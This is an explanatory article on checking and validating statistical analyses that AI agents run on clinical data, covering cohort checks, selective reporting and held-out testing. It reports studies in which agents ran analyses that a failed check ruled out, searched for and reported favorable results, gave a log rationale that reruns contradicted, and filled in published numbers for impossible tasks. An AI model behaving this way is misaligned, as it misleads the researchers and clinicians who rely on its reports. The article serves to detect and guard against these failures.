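A Cox model normally gives one hazard ratio for the whole of follow-up and assumes that the true ratio stays constant (the proportional hazards assumption). Suppose that in the first year of the invented drug study, there were 20 admissions on drug A and 40 on drug B, each in 1,000 patient-years. In the remaining 2,300 patient-years per group, there were 79 admissions on drug A and 92 on drug B. The overall rate ratio is still 0.75, but it combines 0.50 in the first year with 0.86 afterwards. A doctor deciding whether to keep a patient on drug A for five years needs both ratios.

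None of the 18 original analysis runs tested this assumption, although one run's plan mentioned it without any code to follow through. None checked for collinearity either, which occurs when two variables are so closely correlated that a model can't easily separate their effects. In the Moorfields data, the drug regimen was moderately collinear with the period of treatment.

When the researchers later asked for these checks explicitly, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. (The paper reports that figure for the collinearity checks in its results section, but for the proportional hazards tests in its discussion.) So the agent could do the tests but didn't do them unprompted. This is easy to fix, since the request fits in one line of the plan.

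The checks also exposed faults in the published analysis. Several key variables violated the proportional hazards assumption, so the reference hazard ratio of 1.434 is an average over a follow-up in which the true ratio may have changed. The original script also treated eyes from the same patient as independent. A person's two eyes tend to have similar outcomes, so this makes the confidence intervals too narrow. In the extreme case, where every patient contributed two eyes with identical outcomes, the intervals would need to be about 1.4 times as wide.

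The agent's runs also did not account for the link between eyes of the same patient. An agent that copied these faults got full marks on the test, which is a weakness of any test that uses a published result as the right answer.

### Memory and other limits

The agent might have memorized the original paper. To test this, the researchers asked the model about the study in separate sessions with no files attached. It could give published results such as the 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly with the help of web search. But it got the dataset's variable names wrong and could not reproduce the original code or two unpublished statistics about the intervals between injections.

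In several runs the agent also reported 5,794 eyes, although the model could recall the published 5,978, which is good evidence that it calculated the count rather than reciting it. The model may still have chosen Cox regression because it recalled that the published paper used it. The errors in this study are therefore more informative than the successes, since recall could have helped the model get the right answer.

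The test covers one model and one dataset, with three runs per condition, and the data had already been cleaned by hand. Real hospital records would probably produce more errors, including the unit and missing-data problems that cleaning removes.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with older models in *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* Agents had to redo 162 published studies from their methods, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. A run succeeded only if every main result matched the published one in direction and statistical significance. The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 39.9% of runs. Some of its failures may be due to vague methods sections or mistakes in the original papers. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 31% of runs in one agent system and 1% in another, so the software around the model also mattered a lot.

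### Do newer models still make these errors?

AI mostly gets the calculations right. *SPSS 31.0 Versus GPT-5.5* (Strale, German and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a standard statistics program on 13 procedures, including Kaplan-Meier curves and Cox regression. The results were identical or nearly so, and no difference changed a conclusion. But each request named the test, the variables and a clean data file, so the user had already made the kinds of choices that went wrong in the Moorfields runs.

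Newer models still get many of those choices wrong. Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, describe an agent system at the drug company Bayer and a test of about 150 questions, each with one known trap. One question is how many patients had a blood glucose above 250 mg/dL, in records that mix two units. A reading of 15 mmol/L is about 270 mg/dL and should count, but a script that compares 15 with 250 will miss it. Another question is about new cases of gout, and a carelessly written query will also count people who already had it.

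Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 avoided the trap in 62% to 84% of questions, depending on the setup and the database format. A fixed sequence of steps without an agent avoided it in about 50%. Telling the agent to criticize its own work helped in one setup and made little consistent difference in the others. These figures probably overstate how often the agents' queries were correct, because a query that avoided the trap could still contain other errors. AI models also graded the answers, and the two main graders disagreed on 13% to 18% of them.

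Bayer's staff ran into similar problems in real projects. For example, some queries counted billing records instead of hospital stays, or used the wrong starting date, and still returned believable numbers. Ziletti and colleagues report that the mistakes that mattered were all in queries that ran without failing, and that people caught problems by asking whether a number made epidemiological sense.

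In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed all five cancer tasks by predicting survival better than standard methods, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed three. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the gap may be partly due to luck.

A good prediction score doesn't guarantee correct code. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, reviewed the code of 79 survival models that agents had built using Qwen3.8 Flash. Eight mishandled censored patients, those whose follow-up ended before the event. Some code treated these patients as deaths, and some treated them as known to be alive after their follow-up had ended. All eight models still beat the simple baseline. The mistakes were in single components of models that average several predictions, and the averaging probably reduced the harm.

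Perhaps the most worrying result is that agents usually fail to respond correctly when a check fails. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on industrial data with checks that had to pass before the next analysis was valid. The models correctly continued 92% of the time when a check passed, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when one failed. In 174 cases, the agent correctly reported the failed check and then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out.

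The 19% figure understates the quality of the models' reports, because running a forbidden calculation counted as an error even if the agent left the result out. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the failed checks. The models also did far better on 16 genetics tasks whose instructions explained what a failed check meant. Three OpenAI models made the right choice at 62 of 72 failed checks on these tasks. This suggests that the plan for a clinical study should state each check and what to do if it fails.

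### The checks, in order

Checking the cohort before the statistical code matters because a mistake in the cohort makes every later number wrong, even if the code is correct.

**Patient counts.** The script should print how many patients remain after each exclusion. For the drug study, the counts might be 10,000 people with diabetes, 8,800 of them over 40, 2,900 with a first prescription in the right years and 2,500 without earlier heart failure. A clinician can often tell from these counts whether a step removes too many people or too few. The script should also print how many patients are exactly at each limit. At Moorfields, this count would have revealed the 184 eyes. Another test is to run the code on a few invented patients, one just inside each limit, one exactly on it and one just outside.

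An agent can get these counts right if it has detailed instructions for the database. In *VirtualTrialHarness* (2026), the agent's results for all eight cohort tasks on 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients matched the reference, including the counts at each exclusion. But the developers had used the same eight tasks to build the system, so the result does not show how well the system would do on a new study.

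AI models can also check whether individual patients belong in a cohort. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on more than 90% of eligible patients and more than 90% of ineligible ones. But the check covers only patients already in the cohort, so it can't find anyone the code wrongly left out, and it would have passed all 5,794 eyes.

The reviewer compares the model formula in the code with the plan, variable by variable, and looks for extra variables as well as missing ones. This is easier if the plan gives the exact formula, including units such as "vision per five letters". A short program can then compare the variables in the two formulas.

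*CONFIRM* (2026) describes a stricter approach for brain imaging research. An agent turns the research question into a plan in a fixed, machine-readable format. Before reading any outcome data, the system locks the plan and computes its hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the plan. Fixed scripts then fit the models that the plan specifies. Since the agent doesn't write new statistical code for each study, it has far less opportunity to depart from the plan at this stage. These steps wouldn't catch a mistake in the plan or a bug in the fixed scripts.

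**Row counts.** The script should report the number of rows before and after it joins tables or splits follow-up. Splitting one patient's ten years into more rows must not change the number of patients, the number of events or the total follow-up time, so a change in any of them means the code has a bug. These totals can stay the same even when the number of rows is wrong, so the plan should state what starts a new row, such as an injection or a change of drug. A reviewer can then work out by hand how many rows each of a few patients should have.

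**Assumption tests.** The plan should name the tests, because the agent may not run them otherwise. In an example from *VERITAS* (2026), a study of 378 patients with an aggressive brain tumor, the agent's script fitted a Cox model and tested the proportional hazards assumption, finding no clear violation (p = 0.277). Such a result does not prove that the assumption holds, particularly in a small study, so the hazard ratio is worth checking in separate periods too. The plan also needs an instruction for what to do if a test fails, such as "report separate hazard ratios for the first year and for later years".

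**Direction of effect.** Before the analysis, a clinician writes down the expected direction of each main effect and which event the hazard ratio counts. If a result goes the other way, someone checks the code before anyone tries to explain the result. This would have caught the reversed finding about starting vision, but not the hazard ratios of 1.22 to 1.26, which had the right direction and a believable size. Reviewers should also check the code behind expected results, because if they fix only the errors that produce unwelcome findings, the remaining errors will favor what they expected.

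In independent reprogramming, a second analyst writes a new script from the plan and the raw data without seeing the first script. Drug companies often do this for clinical trials. The two analysts then compare their patient counts, numbers of events and main results. The counts should match exactly. Hazard ratios may differ slightly if the two programs handle events on the same day differently, but a gap between 1.43 and 1.26 needs an explanation.

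As with data extraction, a person, ideally one who works in a different programming language, is a better checker than a second run of the same agent. Two people can still misread an unclear rule such as "over 40" in the same way, so they should note every point where the plan left them a choice and ask the plan's author what was meant.

Some agent developers check their software in a similar way. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an agent for bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. Its developers compared its statistical methods with published reference datasets and separate calculations in R. The agent also logs every data record it excludes and why. The comparisons test the tools only once, before anyone uses them, so a second analyst still needs to check the choices an agent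 makes in a particular study.

Nobody knows how many of the Moorfields errors a second analyst would have found, because the researchers compared the runs with an existing script. Reprogramming a whole study also takes up much of the time the agent saved. A reasonable compromise is to reprogram only the cohort and the main model, which covers the missing eyes, the extra variable and the extra rows. The secondary results then get only the quicker checks.

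## Accounting for the analyses an agent tried and did not report

A script can pass every check in the last section and still produce a false finding if the agent ran many analyses and reported the one that came out best. Researchers have always been able to try another outcome, age group or set of adjustments, but each attempt used to take a programmer hours or days. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents fit 100 statistical models to a dataset, choose one and report it. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

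### What cheap tests do to the error rate

If two drugs do not differ, a test at the usual 5% level has a 95% chance of finding no significant difference. The chance that 20 independent tests all do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, at least one test gives a false positive.

An agent can reach 20 tests without doing anything unusual. In the invented study of drugs A and B, it might look at four outcomes (heart failure, heart attack, stroke and death) over one, three and five years, in men, in women and in everyone. That makes 36 analyses. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%. The true chance is lower because the analyses share patients, but a reader who sees only the published analysis can't calculate it.

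The 64% describes a single study. Someone reading a published result wants to know what share of positive findings are true, and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis gave a formula for that in 2005, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*:

share of positive findings that are true = power × *R* / (power × *R* + *α*)

Here *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those researchers test, power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and *α* is the significance level, usually 5%.

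Suppose researchers test 2,100 ideas, of which 100 are true and 2,000 are false (one true idea for every 20 false ones, so *R* is 0.05). At 80% power, they detect 80 of the true effects. They also get false positives for 5% of the 2,000 false ideas, which is 100. So 80 of the 180 positive findings, or 44%, are true. With one true idea for every 100 false ones, there are 500 false positives for the same 80 true findings, and the share drops to 14%.

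Agents can reduce this number in two ways. When a test takes almost no effort, people test less likely ideas, which lowers *R*. And when an agent tries several analyses of each idea, the chance of a false positive rises above 5%. Ioannidis also gave a version of the formula for this second problem. Suppose selective reporting turns a fifth of the results that would have been negative into positive ones. In the first example, that adds four true findings and 380 false ones, so only 84 of 564 positive findings are true, or 15%.

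### Tests of agents under pressure

Researchers ran several experiments in 2026 to test whether agents search for a wanted result. Most used social science data, so the experiments are better evidence of how agents behave than of how often medical findings are wrong.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used a many-analyst study in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Using the same data, the teams found effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each did the task 20 times with a neutral prompt. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 runs, and Codex in 3. The researchers then told the agents to try other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code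 found support in 18 of 20 runs, and Codex in 5.

The estimates barely changed. The share of Claude Code's models with a significant negative effect rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, and Codex's from 23.4% to 24.7%; both changes were within the margin of error. The change came in the step from estimates to conclusion. With the neutral prompt, half of Claude Code's conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, for example that at least four of six outcomes must show a significant negative effect, but with the new prompt only two did. Twelve of the 20 plans now contained no rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs found support.

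The clinical equivalent would be a paper whose abstract recommends the drug even though most of the hazard ratios in its table are not statistically significant. Someone who reran the code would get the same numbers and find nothing wrong with them.

Just telling the agents that they believed in the hypothesis had little effect. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, and these increases could easily be due to chance.

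Miao and colleagues had found the opposite. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief and told it to analyze the data rigorously. On all four questions they tested, agents given opposite beliefs reported different results. Three of the questions were about health: whether coffee is good for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. The agents' results were nearly the same after the first of ten rounds of modeling. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they picked one analysis to report.

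Most of those analyses looked sound when read individually. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 summaries. Human experts read 40 of them, and for 31 of those a majority found no major error. The fault was in how one model was chosen from 100, and each summary described only the chosen model.

That experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated its fourth question, on immigration, and got nearly the same result with the same model, but the effect of the stated belief disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. The paper did not repeat the three health questions, so the newer models might still show an effect on those, though I would not expect a large one.

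A more ordinary request does lead agents to report false findings. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment program, each with 2,000 participants, in which the program had no effect on any of the 18 outcome measures. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and told them to explore the data as they saw fit. Claude Opus 5.5 returned a significant result in 54% of the simulated trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. A single test chosen in advance would be significant in about 5%.

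GPT-6-Luna also returned a significant result in every trial where the program did work. If one program in 21 (4.8%) works, 4.9% of Luna's significant findings come from programs that work, so a significant p-value from Luna is almost no evidence that a program works.

In another experiment, a similar prompt seemed to do no harm. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce 221 results from the data and code of 54 published papers. When the prompt told the agents to look for results that matched the paper, Claude Code's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1%, and Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, mostly because it gave up less often.

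But for nearly all of these tasks, the published number was the right answer, so an agent that searched for it ended up with the correct result. The ten exceptions were tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing. With a neutral prompt and no access to the paper, both agents recognized that all ten were impossible. With the paper and the new prompt, Claude Code recognized this 70% of the time and Codex 60%, and in the other cases they filled in numbers from the paper. The new prompt may not explain Claude Code's lower score, because giving it the paper alone had already cut its score to 63%. Codex still scored 90% with the paper alone, so the prompt probably did affect Codex.

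In February 2026, Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford tested the same two products on four published political science datasets with little or no effect to find (*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*). According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, both agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. When the request instead described the search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents searched through many models, and their results were more inflated when the study design left more choices open.

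Balani and Panda's own experiment, from September 2026, tested only how a model describes results it has been given. An unnamed language model wrote 480 reports on four invented sets of statistics, and a second model judged them. When asked to find anything positive in a study too small to settle the question, the model did not invent an effect, but in all 30 reports it overstated the evidence for no effect, usually by calling the result a clean or credible null. A clinician could read such a report on a small trial as proof that a drug does not work. Asking for harsh criticism instead does not solve the problem, because when the model was asked to be brutally critical of a real and consistent effect, it wrongly cast doubt on it in 29 of 30 reports.

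These experiments disagree largely because their tasks left the agent different amounts of choice. A reproduction has one right answer, but in the employment trial the agent could pick among 18 outcomes, and in the immigration study it could decide what counted as support. The experiments also measured different things, and a count of significant estimates would have missed nearly all of Claude Code's change of verdict.

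Agents can reach different results even when nobody wants a particular result. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses. The agents made different choices, for example measuring trading volume in dollars or in shares, and their results varied considerably. A hospital database offers at least as many choices, such as which codes count as heart failure and when follow-up starts. A researcher who runs the agent five times and keeps only the most favorable result is therefore selecting among analyses, even if the prompt was neutral.

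### A correction that reruns the agent

Ordinary statistics can't correct for a search that nobody recorded. An agent's search has one advantage over a person's, which is that a researcher can reset the agent and make it search again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how far the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result, and then correct the p-value. The method works like this:

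1. The agent analyzes the full data and reports one analysis with its p-value, say 0.03.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, each with perhaps a tenth of the patients, and runs the agent's finished script on each. This is cheap, because it doesn't involve the agent.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into a favorable pile, where that script gives a p-value of 0.03 or less, and a pile of all the others.
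4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyzes each of a few hundred subsamples from the two piles and settles on its own analysis.
5. Each copy then compares its analysis with the original one. They match if they use the same statistical model, including the same patients and outcome, and test the same hypothesis.

If *p* is the reported p-value, *a* the share of matches in the favorable pile and *b* the share in the other pile, then

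corrected p-value = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the original analysis has an uncorrected p-value of 0.03, and the agent chooses that analysis in 40% of favorable subsamples and 10% of the others. The corrected p-value is (0.03 × 0.4) / (0.03 × 0.4 + 0.97 × 0.1), or 0.11, so the finding is no longer significant. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value stays at 0.03.

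When there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of 0.03 or less in 3% of datasets. But this agent is four times as likely to report the analysis in those datasets as in the rest. Of the datasets where it reports the analysis, 11% therefore have a p-value that low, so the p-value corrected for selective reporting is 0.11.

In one real case, GPT-6-Luna reported that support for government help for the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants, with a p-value of 0.0123. It had tried six outcomes and chosen the one with the clearest estimate, but it wrote in its log that this was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Reruns contradicted that explanation, because it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and only 32 of 500 others. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value to 0.03, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold.

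The table covers only GPT-6-Luna and gives the share of datasets with a significant result before and after correction. In the wellness trial, which studied employees' health and productivity, the researchers shuffled the records of who took part, so no real effect remained.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Workplace wellness trial, shuffled | 100% | 8.8% |
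| Simulated trial, smaller real effect | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, larger real effect | 100% | 87.9% |

The 8.8% is three of 34 datasets, which is compatible with a true rate of 5%. The correction also discards real findings. A single test chosen in advance would have detected the smaller effect 78.8% of the time and the larger one 99.0% of the time. The correction also requires 640 agent runs per finding in the first row and 240 in the others. A team that knows its question is better off choosing its analysis in advance.

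The method depends on several assumptions that will often be hard to meet in clinical studies. The prompt must not depend on the data. If a clinician reads the first result and then asks the agent to analyze only women, rerunning the agent cannot reproduce the clinician's choice. The sampling units must also be independent, so in a study like the one at Moorfields, both eyes of a patient would have to go into the same subsample.

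The agent also has to choose the original analysis often enough for the researcher to estimate how frequently it does so. In 19 of 99 simulated trials with no effect, none of the reruns chose it, and the method then treats the finding as not significant. The agent's preference for favorable results must also be about as strong in a small subsample as in the full data. A tenth of the patients in the drug study would have only about 23 admissions in total, and an agent might reasonably pick a simpler model for so few.

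Finally, the script must be correct and the agent must describe its analysis accurately. The Moorfields agent's scripts included a variable that its instructions ruled out, so this can't be taken for granted. Like any p-value, the corrected one doesn't account for confounding or missing admissions.

### The NHANES papers

Medicine already has an example of what happens when testing becomes easy. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical exams and blood samples from about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. The data are public, and free software can load them into a statistics program. For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues searched for papers that used the survey to link one factor to one health condition. They found 341 from the past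 decade. An average of four a year were published from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to October 9.

Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers) caused much of the increase, but they did not show that AI wrote any particular paper. The timing only partly fits chatbots as the cause, since the number of papers jumped from four to 33 in 2022 and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Ready-made software and a formula that anyone could copy may have been enough to start the increase.

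Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant link to a different or nearly different factor, such as vitamin C, cadmium, muscle mass or an overactive bladder. None of the papers corrected for the tests in the others. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one set of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. Only 13 of the links remained significant. The link with inflammatory bowel disease (p = 0.002) was among them, but the link with muscle mass (p = 0.008) was not.

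The 13 is a rough number. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes stronger assumptions about how the tests are related, would have kept all 28, because every p-value was already below 0.05. Both calculations leave out unpublished tests. The latest survey has over 700 variables. If someone tested 700 variables that had nothing to do with depression, about 35 would look significant by chance, which is more than the number of papers.

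Many papers also used only some of the available years. Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation and found that four used all the relevant data. Two papers linked that measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had the data for 1999 to 2020. A reader can't tell whether such choices had innocent reasons or came from a search for the years that gave the best result.

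*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* counted NHANES papers that covered the same exposure and outcome as another paper. It found 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. An agent that searches the literature can mistake two such papers for independent confirmation, even though they may analyze the same people.

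### What to fix, record and report

The most effective protection is an analysis plan that the team publicly registers before the agent sees any outcomes. The plan has to fix the whole analysis, because agents with opposite beliefs still reported different results when Miao and colleagues told them in advance which quantity to estimate. It also needs a rule for the verdict, such as "drug A is better if the whole 95% confidence interval of the hazard ratio is below 1". Claude Code's 18 supportive verdicts show what can happen without such a rule.

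Registration is weaker for hospital records than for a new trial, because the outcomes already exist and someone may have looked. The team can withhold the outcome columns from the agent until the plan is public. An agent can still explore freely afterwards, as long as the paper presents what it finds as an idea to test on other patients. (A held-out cohort can serve for that test, but each further use of it counts as another try.)

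The log should record every model the agent fits and every run a person starts, including abandoned ones. Plans are a poor guide to how many models an agent fits. In the many-analyst study, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run on average, but it fitted about 53. The paper should give both counts.

If the plan contains several tests, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive falls from 64% to about 5%. Drug A's p-value of 0.03 would fail. But the tests must be listed before the analysis, because an agent's count afterwards is unreliable. In a reanalysis of a famous minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, which raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Gunsilius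 and colleagues' correction, which measures the agent's choices instead of counting tests, gave 0.053. In their simulated trials, agents often mentioned a correction in the report but never returned the corrected p-value for the headline finding.

The last item is a report of all reasonable analyses, including those that disagree. For drug A, two definitions of a heart failure admission, three starting points for follow-up and two sets of adjustment variables give 12 analyses. If 11 hazard ratios are between 0.95 and 1.05 and one is 0.75, a doctor can judge how much to rely on the 0.75. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. Its weakness is that it depends on which analyses someone judges plausible, so adding a few extreme ones can make an unusual result look ordinary.

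Agents can do much of this work. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) came closest to a clinical test in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, which used 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry. Their agent first reproduced the findings, then changed one analytical choice at a time and reran the code. It flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings (9.5%) as ones where another reasonable choice could seriously change a conclusion. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and rejected nine, while the tenth needed further review. The rejections are mostly reassuring about the papers, but they cast doubt on the agent's judgment of which choices are reasonable.

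That result probably doesn't carry over to a new drug comparison. Many of the registry findings were simple descriptions, such as how often a cancer occurs or the average age at diagnosis, which leave less room for choice than a comparison of two treatments. Changing one choice at a time also misses results that depend on a combination of choices. Running the alternative analyses is still worth the computing time, provided that a clinician and a statistician approve the list before anyone sees the results.

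## Validating a finding on patients the agent has not seen

A finding can hold up under every reasonable change to the analysis and still be a fluke of the patients in the study. To test for this, the team finalizes the finding and the entire analysis script, then runs the script once on a held-out cohort.

Rerunning an agent's script on new participants is a powerful test because the agent has no choices left to make. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated employment trials, GPT-6-Luna returned a significant result in 98% of the trials with no real effect. If each of those scripts were run on 2,000 new participants, only about 5% of the results would be significant again, because each script names one outcome and one model. Half of those would point in the opposite direction, so two or three of every 100 false findings would survive. The number of analyses the agent had tried would not matter,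 because the new participants' data could not have influenced which one it picked.

A pass shows that the pattern exists beyond the patients who suggested it. It doesn't show what causes the pattern.

A failed validation can be very weak evidence against a finding if the cohort is small. In the invented drug study, if the true hazard ratio were 0.75, the 500 held-out patients would have about 25 admissions on drug A and 33 on drug B. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.45 to 1.26. The test would reach p < 0.05 only about 19% of the time, and the estimated hazard ratio would be above 1 about 14% of the time. For an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, the team would need about 3,300 held-out patients, which is more than the hospital has. A team in this position should report the interval rather than a pass or a fail, and look for more patients elsewhere.

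### Which patients to hold out

The simplest method is to choose the held-out patients at random. They then differ only by chance from the patients the agent analyzed, so testing a finding on them is a good way to expose flukes.

But both groups in a random split come from the same place, so any quirk of that place that helps the model in one group also helps it in the other. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a blood test for heart damage only when a patient worries them. They test 300 of 1,000 patients, and 90 of those later need admission. Of the 700 patients they don't test, only 35 do. A model that uses only whether a doctor ordered the test has a concordance of 0.74, and it will score about the same on a random held-out group. At a hospital that tests everyone, the variable has the same value for every patient, and the concordance is 0.5. Holding out whole hospitals instead of random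 patients would expose this problem.

Splitting patients by date comes closest to how a doctor would use the result, which is on patients who arrive later. The team might analyze prescriptions from 2015 to 2018 and test the finding on those from 2019 and 2020. This can expose findings that depend on practices that have since changed. For example, American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes on October 1, 2015, so a rule for "no earlier heart failure" may work differently on records from before and after that date. But the latest patients have the shortest follow-up, so the team has to follow patients in both periods for the same number of months.

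An external cohort can differ from the original data in hospital, patients and period all at once. In one well-known case, which involved no research agent, a model did badly on such a cohort after hospitals across the US had already started using it. The model, offered by Epic, the country's largest supplier of hospital record software, scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a concordance of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, ran it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

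A finding that fails in an external cohort may be a fluke, or it may be true only at the hospitals where the team found it. Testing it on a second held-out group, drawn at random from those original hospitals, helps to show which. A finding that holds in this group but fails in the external cohort is real but local. A team with data from several hospitals can therefore hold out all patients from one or two hospitals and a random sample from each of the others.

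Few AI research systems have passed any outside test. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that go from idea to result and on to a new idea without a person. Seven checked their results only by rerunning their own code, and the developers of the eighth claimed a validation that no outsider had checked. The ninth was validated externally, but it predates language-model agents. Most of the systems do computing research, so these numbers are only a loose guide to medicine.

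### How information leaks into the analysis

A held-out cohort loses its value if information about its patients reaches the analysis before the test. This is called leakage, and it is usually accidental.

A common cause of misleading validation results is preparing the data before splitting it. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) simulated 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 variables unrelated to the classes. They picked the 100 variables that best matched the classes across all 50 samples, then tested a simple classifier by repeatedly holding some samples out. It was wrong only 3% of the time because they had already used the held-out samples to choose the variables. On new samples it would be wrong 50% of the time. An agent can make a milder version of this mistake in one line of code, for example by filling blank cells with averages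 calculated from the whole table. The remedy is to split the data first, then use only the analysis patients to choose variables and calculate averages.

The same person can also end up on both sides of the split. If a script had assigned each eye in the Moorfields data separately, many patients would have had one eye in the analysis and the other in the test. Repeat hospital stays and duplicate records cause the same problem. The script should split by patient number. With an external cohort, someone has to check whether patients moved between the two hospitals, or whether two public databases took data from the same clinic.

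Agents add a new way for held-out data to leak into the analysis, because they can open the test file. An agent usually has access to a whole folder. If the held-out data are in it, the agent may open them for a harmless reason, such as checking that the column names match, and print a few rows with their outcomes. It may also see a test score after fixing a script that crashed on the test data and rerunning it. The agent may then look for another "bug" if the score is poor, but will probably stop if it is good.

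Agents in the Moorfields study and in Peng and colleagues' test often ran analyses they should not have, so telling an agent not to look at the held-out outcomes is weak protection. Storing those outcomes under an account the agent can't access is safer. The agent can test its script on a few invented patient records with the same columns, and a person or a fixed program can then run the final version on the held-out data.

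The hardest leak to prevent comes from the language model's training data, which may include papers about the test patients. This seemed to have happened with the Moorfields agent, whose model gave published results without the data. The risk is greatest with public databases such as MIMIC-IV and NHANES. Suppose a team asks an agent for a promising predictor of death in MIMIC-IV, and the agent proposes one that a 2022 paper found there. The predictor will probably pass no matter how the team splits the database, because the held-out patients' data helped produce the 2022 finding. Testing on private records, or on records of events that happened after the model's training data ends, avoids most of this problem.

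People also leak information about the test patients to the agent. If a researcher sees a disappointing test score, rewrites the prompt and restarts the agent, they have passed on some of that information, even if they never mention the score.

### Why a second look costs so much

Suppose a held-out cohort has 400 patients, half of whom have the outcome, and 100 classifiers predict it by guessing. Each is right for 200 patients on average, give or take about 10. The best of the 100 will typically be right for about 225, or 56%. A single guessing classifier would have only about a 0.7% chance of scoring that high. Someone who hears only about the best classifier will therefore be impressed, even though it will be right about half the time on new patients.

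Cohort size matters more than the number of tries. The best of 1,000 guessers scores about 58%, while the best of 100 guessers scores 52% when there are 4,000 patients.

An agent that uses each score to improve the next model inflates the test score more than one that just keeps the best model. Suppose it takes the same 100 guessers, reverses the predictions of every one that scored below 50%, and lets all of them vote. After the reversal, the guessers are right for an average of about 52% of the 400 test patients. The vote combines these small advantages and is right for about 65% of the test patients, but still only 50% of new ones. Letting several models vote is an ordinary way to improve predictions, so an agent could do this without intending to cheat.

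Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, found a way to answer many questions from one held-out cohort. A gatekeeper program holds the data, and the analyst (or the agent) can only submit models to it. For each model, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the model's score on the analysis patients and on the held-out patients.
2. If the scores differ by less than a set margin, it returns the score from the analysis patients. The analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out patients, except that they gave a similar score.
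3. If the scores differ by more than the margin, the model has probably fitted chance patterns. The program returns the held-out score with a small random error, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

It also varies the margin slightly at random, so nobody can work out the exact held-out score by asking many nearly identical questions.

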